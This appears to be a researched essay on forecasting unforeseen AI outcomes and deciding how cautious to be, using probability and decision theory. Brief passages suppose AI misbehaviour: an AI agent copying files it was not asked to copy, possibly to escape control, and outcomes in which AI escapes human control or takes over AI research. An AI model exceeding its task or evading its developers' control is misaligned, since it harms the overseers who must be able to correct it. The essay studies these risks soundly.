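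Suppose a forecaster has recorded 40 surprises from AI systems and sorted them into 12 kinds. Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that dates back to the 19th-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. That rule puts the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind at 1/41, or about 2%. Raising α to 0.5 makes the chance 7/41, or about 17%, on the same data. Schipper treats α and θ as facts about the forecaster, which an observer could work out from the bets the forecaster would accept.

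Schipper says that novelties can destroy humanity as well as create opportunities for it. The rule assigns a single probability to novelties, good and bad together.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Another estimate relies more on the data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases that are the only ones of their kind. If six of the 40 surprises are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%.

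To see why it works, take a kind of surprise that has probability *p* of turning up in each case. The chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* cases is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by *n* gives

sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the next case belongs to a kind that hasn't appeared in the first *n* is, on average,

sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

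The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p* in each term. This factor is close to 1 for rare kinds, and common kinds add almost nothing to either sum because they have nearly always appeared several times.

The estimate is shaky when there are few cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error is no larger than

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*)

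With 40 cases, the guaranteed limit on the error is about 83 percentage points, so the true chance that the next case is of a new kind could be anything from zero to 98%. Lowering the limit to five percentage points takes about 10,300 cases. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can estimate this chance reliably for every possible pattern of rare and common kinds, so forecasters have to assume something about the pattern.

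Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers 15 times when asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It says Saudi Arabia eight times, gives two other answers twice each, and gives three answers once each. The estimated chance that the next answer will be new is the share of answers that appeared only once, which is 3/15, or 20%. This is close to the 21% that they assumed as the true figure, but if one of the three rare answers had been another "Saudi Arabia", the estimate would have dropped to 13%. They suggest moving estimates like this towards 50%, and further when more of the evidence comes from answers seen only once. This makes the estimate steadier, but it also makes it depend on somebody's choice of 50%.

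The estimate also depends on what counts as a separate kind of surprise. If two of the six one-off surprises are versions of the same thing, only four kinds have appeared once, and the estimate falls from 15% to 10%. A forecaster would have to decide, for example, whether the insecure-code experiment and its later variations with bad advice are one kind or several.

### Counting unseen failures and unseen knowledge

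AI developers face a version of this problem when they decide how long to test a system before releasing it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing.

A developer can decide when to stop testing by tracking an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is already below some threshold, such as 10%. The gambler loses money whenever a session turns up a new kind of failure and gains a little whenever a session doesn't. While the true chance is still above the threshold, the game is unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The same limit applies to a consistent forecaster's credence. So if the gambler reaches 20 times the starting money, the developer can stop testing with 95%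 confidence that the chance is below the threshold. This guarantee holds even if the developer checks after every session.

Li, Hays and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When a cheaper AI judge did most of the labelling, the number of fully checked labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

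A 10% limit applies to each session, so the chance of a new kind of failure across many sessions can be higher. If the chance were 10% per session, ten users working separately would have a 65% chance of meeting at least one between them. The limit also doesn't reflect how serious the failure is.

The method counts only sessions that someone has labelled as failures, so every unknown it predicts is bad. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) use similar statistics to estimate something good, the knowledge a language model has but hasn't expressed. They repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems and discarded any they couldn't verify. ChatGPT-4o named 702 real theorems, fewer than the 868 from the older ChatGPT-3.5. But many of ChatGPT-4o's theorems came up only rarely, so they estimated that it knew more in total, about 1,189 compared with 1,064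 for the older model. Across their experiments, models typically expressed only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge.

The study of failures and the study of theorems can't show whether AI's unknowns tend to be good or bad, because the researchers chose the direction when they decided what to count. A forecaster who wants to learn the direction from data has to record both good and bad surprises and label each one. If 8 of the 12 kinds of surprise so far were bad, and new kinds follow the same pattern, a 15% chance of something new splits into a 10% chance of something bad and a 5% chance of something good. But people probably record bad surprises more often than good ones, so the 8 in 12 share may be too high.

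All these estimates assume that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for differences between test tasks and those in real use, but only if the developer knows what the differences are. Nobody knows this about a future system much more capable than any existing one.

### Reference classes

Forecasters can also use the results of similar past cases, known as a reference class, instead of listing possibilities. Someone planning a railway doesn't need to think of everything that might go wrong, because the average result for past railways already includes the effects of floods, strikes and lawsuits that nobody foresaw.

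The planner of a large construction project could use Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's figures to correct a forecast, multiplying the expected cost by 1.39 and the expected benefits by 0.90. This evidence-based correction makes the forecast more pessimistic, but it suits only forecasters who resemble the planners of such projects.

AI has no obvious reference class. It could be grouped with other inventions or with more intelligent species, and the two give different base rates. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel compares the evidence on misaligned AI with the evidence on climate change. Climate researchers have models they have reason to trust, and evidence of how earlier temperature changes affected people and other species. Researchers studying the risk from misaligned AI have loose analogies, abstract arguments, and the behaviour of current systems, which may be very unlike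 future ones. They also have the evolution of human intelligence, but that is a single case and differs from AI in important ways.

Garfinkel thinks people who study threats to human survival worry so much about AI partly because it is hard to study. When someone first hears about a possible threat, it may be reasonable to put 10% credence in it. If they could study it properly, there would be about a 90% chance of their becoming less worried. Most threats that are easy to study therefore drop down the list, leaving the hard-to-study ones near the top. Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. A person can believe that a clearer view of AI would probably reassure them, and still worry more about AI than about climate change because they don't have that view.

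### The chance that the argument is wrong

Sometimes the missing possibility is a mistake in the forecaster's own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a scientific report gives the probability of a disaster, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability of the disaster, *X*, is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | sound) × P(sound) + P(*X* | unsound) × P(unsound)

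Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release between four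 and eight megatons of energy. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the test released 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Some people feared that a particle accelerator in the United States could produce a strange form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. A safety study put the probability below two in a billion for each year of operation. The study's argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

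The study was flawed because it used the survival of the Earth as evidence of safety, which has the same weakness as counting only the inventions that people survived. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the study's original limit.

One objection to the formula is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but say their method raises estimates because they apply it to very small ones, where almost any alternative figure is higher. The method would lower very high estimates.

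### From 99% to 90%

Langosco's worked example in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* makes an allowance of this kind when it goes from 99% to 90%. He says the figures are only an illustration, and he gives no probability that the forecaster's picture of AI is wrong. But the formula shows what the two figures together imply. If *e* is the chance of error and *r* is the risk of disaster when there is an error, then

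0.90 = 0.99(1 − *e*) + *re*

so *r* = 0.99 − 0.09/*e*.

| Chance that the picture is wrong | Risk of disaster if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 100% | 90% |

The same nine-point reduction can therefore reflect very different beliefs. A forecaster in the first row thinks the picture is unlikely to be wrong, but would be very hopeful if it were. A forecaster in the last row is sure the picture is wrong and still expects disaster.

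Langosco's example is closest to the last row, because his forecaster says the picture is "almost certainly wrong". The reduction comes from a 10% chance of good surprises and, he stresses, not from pure uncertainty. He thinks people should be uncertain about specific parts of their picture instead of letting a general doubt pull every belief towards 0%, 50% or 100%. He also sees no reason why general doubt should cap confidence in disaster at 80% rather than 1% or 0.1%.

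### What the allowance pulls towards

The same formula applies to sceptics. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 1%, allows a 20% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and thinks the risk would be 50% in that case. Their overall estimate should be (0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 10.8%, or about 11 times what they started with.

If a person's own argument gives a probability of *m*, the allowance for error changes it by

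*e* × (*r* − *m*)

It raises the estimate if *r* is higher than *m* and lowers it if *r* is lower. So the allowance has no direction of its own. It pulls the estimate towards *r*, the fallback estimate that the person would use if their argument failed. With a 20% chance of error, the results are:

| Estimate before the allowance | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 50% | Fallback of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
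| Pessimist, 99% | 79.4% | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| Sceptic, 1% | 1% | 10.8% | 18.8% |

If they share a fallback, both move towards it but still end up far apart. They may well not share one. Garfinkel has noticed that some people who are very worried about AI seem to start from a probability near 50% and want evidence before lowering it, while he and others start low and need arguments to raise it. He adds that it is unclear how to choose a starting point when evidence is so thin, and that this helps explain why estimates of the risk differ so much.

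A sceptic could therefore object to the 50% in the example. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, criticises people who give an implausible claim a probability of 1% or more without much new evidence, and then argue that the stakes justify acting on even that probability. On this view, a fallback of 50% needs an argument. That is fair, but a fallback of 1% needs one too, because it implies that the sceptic's reasoning could fail completely without making disaster any more likely.

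Good independent arguments make the fallback matter less. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for giving three separate reasons why any black holes it made would be harmless. Each reason covers the possibility that the earlier ones are wrong. If the AI sceptic had two independent arguments, each giving a risk of 1% with a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be only 4%. The overall risk estimate would be about 3% instead of 11%. This works only if the arguments don't share an assumption, and many arguments on both sides of the AI debate do.

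Forecasters can also count the allowance twice. If a sceptic's 1% already includes the chance of being wrong, adding it again makes the estimate too high. People who give a probability of AI catastrophe often don't say whether it includes this allowance, which is the confusion Ngo described.

### When someone thinks of a new possibility

Sometimes a missing possibility comes to light, and the forecaster has to fit it in. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they call reverse Bayesianism. The new possibility takes some probability from the old ones, but the old ones keep the same proportions to each other. For any two old possibilities *E* and *F*,

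P_new(*E*) / P_new(*F*) = P_old(*E*) / P_old(*F*)

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to AI bringing great benefits, 30% to it changing little, and 10% to it escaping human control. Someone then points out that a small group could use AI to seize power, and the forecaster gives this 20%. The other three probabilities each shrink by a fifth, to 48%, 24% and 8%, and stay in the ratio 6:3:1.

The total probability of the two bad outcomes has risen from 10% to 28%. If the new possibility had been a good one, such as AI helping countries avoid wars, the forecaster would have changed the old figures in the same way, and the total for bad outcomes would have fallen to 8%. Reverse Bayesianism applies the same rule to both possibilities, and it doesn't determine how much probability either should get.

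A forecaster who already has a catch-all category can take the new possibility out of it instead. *Unforeseen Evidence* describes an event that represents whatever nobody yet understands, which forecasters divide up as they make discoveries. If the forecaster had started with 48%, 24% and 8% for the three known possibilities and 20% for "something else", they might move 15 of those 20 points to the power grab and leave the first three unchanged. Their outlook would still get worse if they had assumed that "something else" would be as good as the rest.

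The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the old proportions should sometimes change. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house after claiming to be working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, although the person had already thought of both.

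Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose an AI agent copies files that nobody asked it to copy, and its developers think it was probably preparing to escape rather than trying to do its job. Then a colleague notices that its instructions could be read as a request for a backup. The developers had missed this innocent explanation, so they should raise the odds that the agent was trying to do its job rather than escape. A new explanation can also be worrying, in which case they should lower those odds.

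Other work also finds that the rule is less general than it looks. Schipper shows that the novelty rule given earlier fits reverse Bayesianism, but that some other reasonable-looking ways of predicting novelty don't. In the *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) model, a discovery can make people less certain, because they don't know how to interpret it, or more certain, because they learn something about what they had been missing.

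It also matters who points out the new possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the objection that people may reveal possibilities strategically. An AI company has reason to mention benefits that nobody had considered, and a campaigner against AI has reason to mention dangers. Someone who hears from only one of them will learn of only benefits or only dangers, and should allow for possibilities that the speaker had no reason to mention.

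### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters can check some of these allowances against their record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, made forecasts about threats to humanity. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The tournament also covered three standard tests of language models. The superforecasters had put the probability of the results AI achieved on them at between 7% and 20%, and the specialists had put it at between 21% and 44%.

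Both groups underestimated progress, although the specialists did so by less. These are only four results, and they probably aren't independent.

Most forecasters in 2022 underestimated how fast AI would improve, but *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and several others published in April 2025, overestimated it. The scenario describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by members of the same team, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed.

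The tournament's record suggests raising today's forecasts of test scores, while the scenario's record suggests slowing down forecasts that already assume very rapid progress. Neither correction shows whether the outcome will be good, because both faster and slower progress could turn out well or badly.

On Metaculus, the median date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved later during 2025. Part of such a shift can happen even if the earlier forecasts were sound. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each future year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, every year without it moves the median date one year later. Only a larger shift would suggest that forecasters had learned something about the speed of progress.

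## Why a bad surprise can matter more than its probability

Forecasters who can't tell whether AI's surprises will be good or bad still have to decide how careful to be. Many people think forecasters should prepare mainly for bad surprises, even if good ones are just as likely, because a large loss can do more harm than an equally large gain does good.

This claim concerns only the last of the four questions about direction, whether bad surprises hurt more than good ones help. It doesn't imply that any bad surprise is more likely. People who buy fire insurance don't expect their house to burn down. Similarly, someone can expect most surprises from AI to be good and still want to spend a lot on preventing the worst ones.

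### Diminishing returns

Suppose AI has an even chance of raising everyone's consumption by half or cutting it by half. Average consumption stays the same, but the loss hurts more than the gain helps, because people need their first dollars more than their last ones. Economists express this with a utility function, a formula for how well off people are at each level of consumption, *c*. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the gamble is as good as a guaranteed consumption of

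√(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.87

times today's level. People should therefore dislike it as much as a sure loss of about 13%.

In a common family of utility functions, a parameter, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility is the case where γ is 1. The gamble is as bad as a sure loss of 25% if γ is 2, and about 33% if γ is 3.

Diminishing returns hardly matter for small surprises. Under logarithmic utility, if the gamble is over 1% of consumption instead of half, it is only as bad as a sure loss of 0.005%. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to give extra weight to upheavals, but not to the ordinary disappointments that make up most of the record so far.

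### Losses that nothing can repair

People can recover from losing half their consumption if the economy grows again, but not from extinction, and perhaps not from a permanent dictatorship. If each surprise has a 1% chance of causing ruin of this kind, the chance of getting through 100 surprises without it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Average wealth can hide the risk of ruin that builds up over repeated surprises. Suppose each surprise has a 1% chance of causing ruin and otherwise makes people 2% richer. After 100 surprises, the survivors are about seven times as rich as at the start, and the average over all outcomes, counting ruin as zero, is 2.7 times the starting level. After 1,000 surprises, the average is about 17,000 times the starting level, so someone who cares only about average wealth would accept every one of these gambles, even though the chance that anyone survives them all is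 about 1 in 23,000.

The earlier argument that people fix bad surprises and keep good ones doesn't apply to ruin, because nobody is left in a position to fix it. Good surprises can be permanent too, as the eradication of smallpox has been so far, but a permanent gain doesn't protect against later ruin unless it lowers the risk. A discovery that cut the chance of ruin from 1% to 0.1% per surprise would raise the chance of surviving the next 100 surprises from 37% to 90%.

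### The value of waiting

People have a further reason to be careful about an irreversible step if they might learn more before taking it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. People can still build later if they wait, but they can't get the wilderness back if they build and then find out that it was valuable. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of what people can learn by delaying such a decision. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

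Suppose developers could launch an AI system this year or next. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case launching it does 100 units of irreversible harm. Otherwise it is safe and brings 10 units of benefit each year it runs. By next year, the developers will know whether it is safe.

- If they launch now, the expected value is (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 100) = 8.
- If they wait, and launch only if the system is safe, it is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

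Launching now looks better than never launching, but waiting is better still. If the developers waited and learned nothing, launching next year would have an expected value of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 100) = −1, so they would not launch and would get zero. Economists measure option value in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. The quasi-option value is what learning adds once the developers have decided to wait, which is 9 here. The other measure is the net advantage of waiting over launching now, which is only 1.

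This example doesn't assume that people dislike risk, so even someone who cares only about averages has a reason for caution. But that reason holds only if the developers learn a lot by waiting. Suppose that next year's test always passes safe systems but misses some dangerous ones. Waiting is then better than launching now only if the test catches more than 90% of the dangerous ones. If developers can find out how a system behaves only by using it widely, they may learn almost nothing by waiting.

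### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the mere possibility of extreme losses can outweigh everything else in a decision. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

1. If future growth follows a normal bell curve of known width, extreme losses are so rare that they add little to the expected harm.
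2. Nobody knows the width, and people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data gives a curve with a "fat tail", on which the probability of extreme losses falls much more slowly.
3. As consumption collapses towards zero, each remaining unit of it becomes more valuable, and this value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is therefore infinite.

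Taken literally, Weitzman's result implies that people should give up almost anything today to guarantee a little consumption after a catastrophe. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the probability distribution still has too fat a tail after any finite number of observations. Weitzman concluded that the less precisely people know a tiny probability of disaster, the more reason they have to take it into account.

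Weitzman's example was global warming. He put the chance of eventual warming of more than 10°C at about 5%, and of more than 20°C at about 1%, and called these figures extremely crude. To get a finite answer, he had to limit how bad the end of civilisation would be, and the answer depended heavily on that limit.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem needs special conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives a simplified version in which the probability density at low levels of consumption is proportional to *c*ᵏ, so a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Each time consumption halves, the probability of falling that far is divided by 2ᵏ⁺¹ and the harm is multiplied by 2ᵞ⁻¹, so the expected harm is finite only if the first factor is larger than the second.

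| γ | *k* | Probability at each halving | Harm at each halving | Probability × harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | Divided by 5.7 | Multiplied by 2.8 | Halves | Finite |
| 3.5 | 1 | Divided by 4 | Multiplied by 5.7 | Grows by 41% | Infinite |

The expected harm is infinite only if γ is at least *k* + 2, so a fat tail isn't enough by itself. Meeting that condition requires a very fat tail, a very strong dislike of risk, or some of both.

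Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. That assumption implies that people should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. He would treat the collapse of consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, since real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

He adds that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, the harm they would do is no reason to prefer one policy to another. With AI the difficulty is worse, because a world without advanced AI also has some chance of collapse. If the expected harm is infinite whether or not people build advanced AI, the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other.

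These objections refute the claim that extreme losses deserve unlimited weight, but not the more modest claim that they can deserve a lot. Nordhaus himself says that extreme events are sometimes very important. His example is planners deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They might start with earthquakes that happen once in 100 years and then consider rarer ones. If the safe distance eventually levels off, the rare earthquakes have mattered a great deal, but the planners can still make a decision. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about its technicalities.

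The argument for caution about AI doesn't depend on the harm being infinite. Many people who worry about AI put the risk of catastrophe at several percent or more, which is too high to count as the far tail of the distribution.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

If people put a finite value on survival, they can calculate how much risk to accept. Charles Jones does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) for an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction.

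In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from using AI for another year is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

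Under logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and they have accepted a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all, even under logarithmic utility, because the first year's loss would be 12% and its gain only 10%. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

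His second model has a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either everyone dies at once or growth speeds up. If growth speeds up, death rates may also halve, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones also considers an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest extinction risk that would be worth taking.

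| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The figure for infinite consumption is only 7.1% because the utility function has an upper limit. When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions make utility equal to 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is 1 today. People now have a utility of 6, and it can never exceed 7, however rich they become. Going from 6 to 7 would be worth a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually take them close to 7 anyway, and allowing for this halves the acceptable risk to one in 14, or 7.1%.

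Longer lives change the answer because they don't run into diminishing returns the way extra consumption does. They give people more years of life, which is also what extinction would take away. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even without any extra consumption.

In Jones's examples, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether people also live longer. If consumption becomes infinite but lifespans stay the same, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If people also live longer, reducing the discount rate raises it from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. The 91% figure assumes that births keep pace with a growing population. In another example, with a fixed number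 of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Diminishing returns are therefore a strong argument against risking extinction for wealth, but a weak one against risking it for longer lives. Jones points out that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because the survivors of a lesser disaster can rebuild. On their view, the acceptable risks would be lower.

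*The AI Dilemma* also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. An extension on the Effective Altruism Forum adds pauses to the model. According to a correction from August 2025, a coding error had affected the original results on pauses, and some pause is best in certain cases.

### The cost of delay

Delaying advanced AI can also harm people, because about 170,000 people die every day and an advanced AI system might be able to cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

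He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the health of a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. With a risk *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

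The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Bostrom's later models often discount the future by 3% a year. At that rate, the remaining 40 years are worth about 18 years today, and the 1,400 years about 33. The acceptable risk then falls to about 44%, which is still far higher than most people would accept.

His later models also let people wait while AI becomes safer. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, people should develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, since researchers can learn most once they have the real system to study. If they run safety tests, they should launch sooner if the system passes and later if it keeps failing.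 Option value is again the reason a short delay can be worthwhile even when the case against long delays is strong.

How long to wait before launching advanced AI depends on whose survival matters. Bostrom considers only people alive today. He describes earlier work with a simple rule that launch should wait until the yearly improvement in safety is no greater than the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and by this rule should want a launch in about five months. If the aim is for humanity to survive, only dangers to all of humanity count. If those total 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%.

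*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that launching AGI with a risk of a few percent to humanity's survival can easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that people who value only their own survival should be willing to gamble more, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch earlier instead of making everyone safer.

Bostrom says in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that deciding the best date overall would also mean weighing other important considerations, including humanity's long-run survival. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that ordinary people already care about more than their own life expectancy, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

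Delay can also have irreversible effects. People who die during a pause can't benefit from what comes after it, and Bostrom worries that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban. He also says that development might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or computer hardware might keep improving and make progress dangerously sudden once the pause ends. These possibilities mean that waiting isn't automatically safe, but he doesn't give them probabilities, so they don't show that a pause would do more harm than good. The harms of delay therefore limit how much caution is worthwhile, but they defeat the case for caution only if a particular delay would do more harm than it prevented.

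### When precaution forbids every option

Under the strong precautionary principle, people should not take a step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rule forbids every option, because doing nothing can also cause serious harm. Banning a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Sunstein thinks the rule seems useful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

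Nassim Taleb and several co-authors defended a narrower version in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They would apply it only to harms that could spread through a whole system and cause irreversible ruin, and use ordinary risk management for everything else. They argued that it rules out genetically modified crops, which could spread across the world, but not nuclear power, because the damage from a nuclear accident is mostly local.

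The narrow principle avoids Sunstein's objection when only one option carries a risk of ruin. With AI, both options may carry that risk. A superintelligence could destroy humanity, but it might also prevent an engineered pandemic that would otherwise do so. The principle would then forbid both building it and not building it.

People can still compare the total chance of ruin under each option. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing ruin but would otherwise remove all other dangers of ruin, which total 0.1% a year. Never building it becomes the riskier choice after about 105 years. But if waiting 20 years halves the risk from AI to 5%, the total risk of waiting is about 7%, lower than the 10% risk of launching now. Sunstein's argument defeats rules that count the dangers of only one option, but it doesn't rule out giving extra weight to ruin, as long as ruin gets the same weight whatever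 its source.

### When the gains are as large as the losses

Diminishing returns make losses count for more than equal gains, but the gains from AI might be large enough to outweigh this. If γ, which measures how quickly returns diminish, is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit. Jones finds that any risk short of certain extinction is then worth taking for infinite consumption. He considers this unappealing and prefers higher values of γ. Even with those values, a good future could be enormously valuable if it contained many more people or much longer lives.

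An enormous gain from AI can offset the risk of extinction when the alternative is never building it, but not when people could get the same gain later, because extinction would rule out the later gain too. Suppose a good future with AI is worth *V*, and launching now has a 90% chance of achieving it. Waiting ten years carries a 1% chance of some other disaster but cuts the risk from AI to 5%. The expected value is 0.90*V* for launching now and 0.99 × 0.95*V*, or about 0.94*V*, for waiting, so waiting is better however large *V* is. Similarly, in Bostrom's models, making life after superintelligence 10,000 times better affects the best launch date little more than making it moderately better.

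### Tiny probabilities and counting twice

Large stakes can also make very small probabilities seem decisive. If the risk of extinction from AI were one in five million, as Thorstad once estimated, the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people would be 1,600. That would justify some spending on safety, as other dangers of that size do. But if extinction also prevented 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss would be 2 billion lives, and almost any precaution would seem worthwhile. The same reasoning would seem to justify precautions against countless other unlikely disasters, including one that the first precaution might cause.

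This is a good reason to reject arguments that rely on a tiny probability and an almost unlimited loss, and Nordhaus's asteroid example is a good reason to limit the loss. The first reason doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% and counts only people alive today, because their expected loss is 400 million lives.

A different mistake is to count the seriousness of a loss twice. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 30. If a forecaster thinks the loss has a 2% chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.6, so the precaution isn't worth buying. If they report 5% to be on the safe side, the expected loss rises to 1.5 and the precaution looks worthwhile. But the 30 already reflects how bad the loss would be, and the loss is no more likely than before.

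The same mistake is possible with Jones's figures, which already include diminishing returns and the loss of everyone's future. Someone who halves them again because extinction is irreversible needs to name a harm the model left out, such as the loss of any chance to rebuild.

Forecasters can be cautious without double counting if they report the probability they believe and allow for the size of the loss only when they decide what to do. A precaution that removes the risk is worth buying if it costs less than the probability multiplied by the loss, so a forecaster who puts the risk at 2% should still recommend it if the loss would be more than 50 times the cost.
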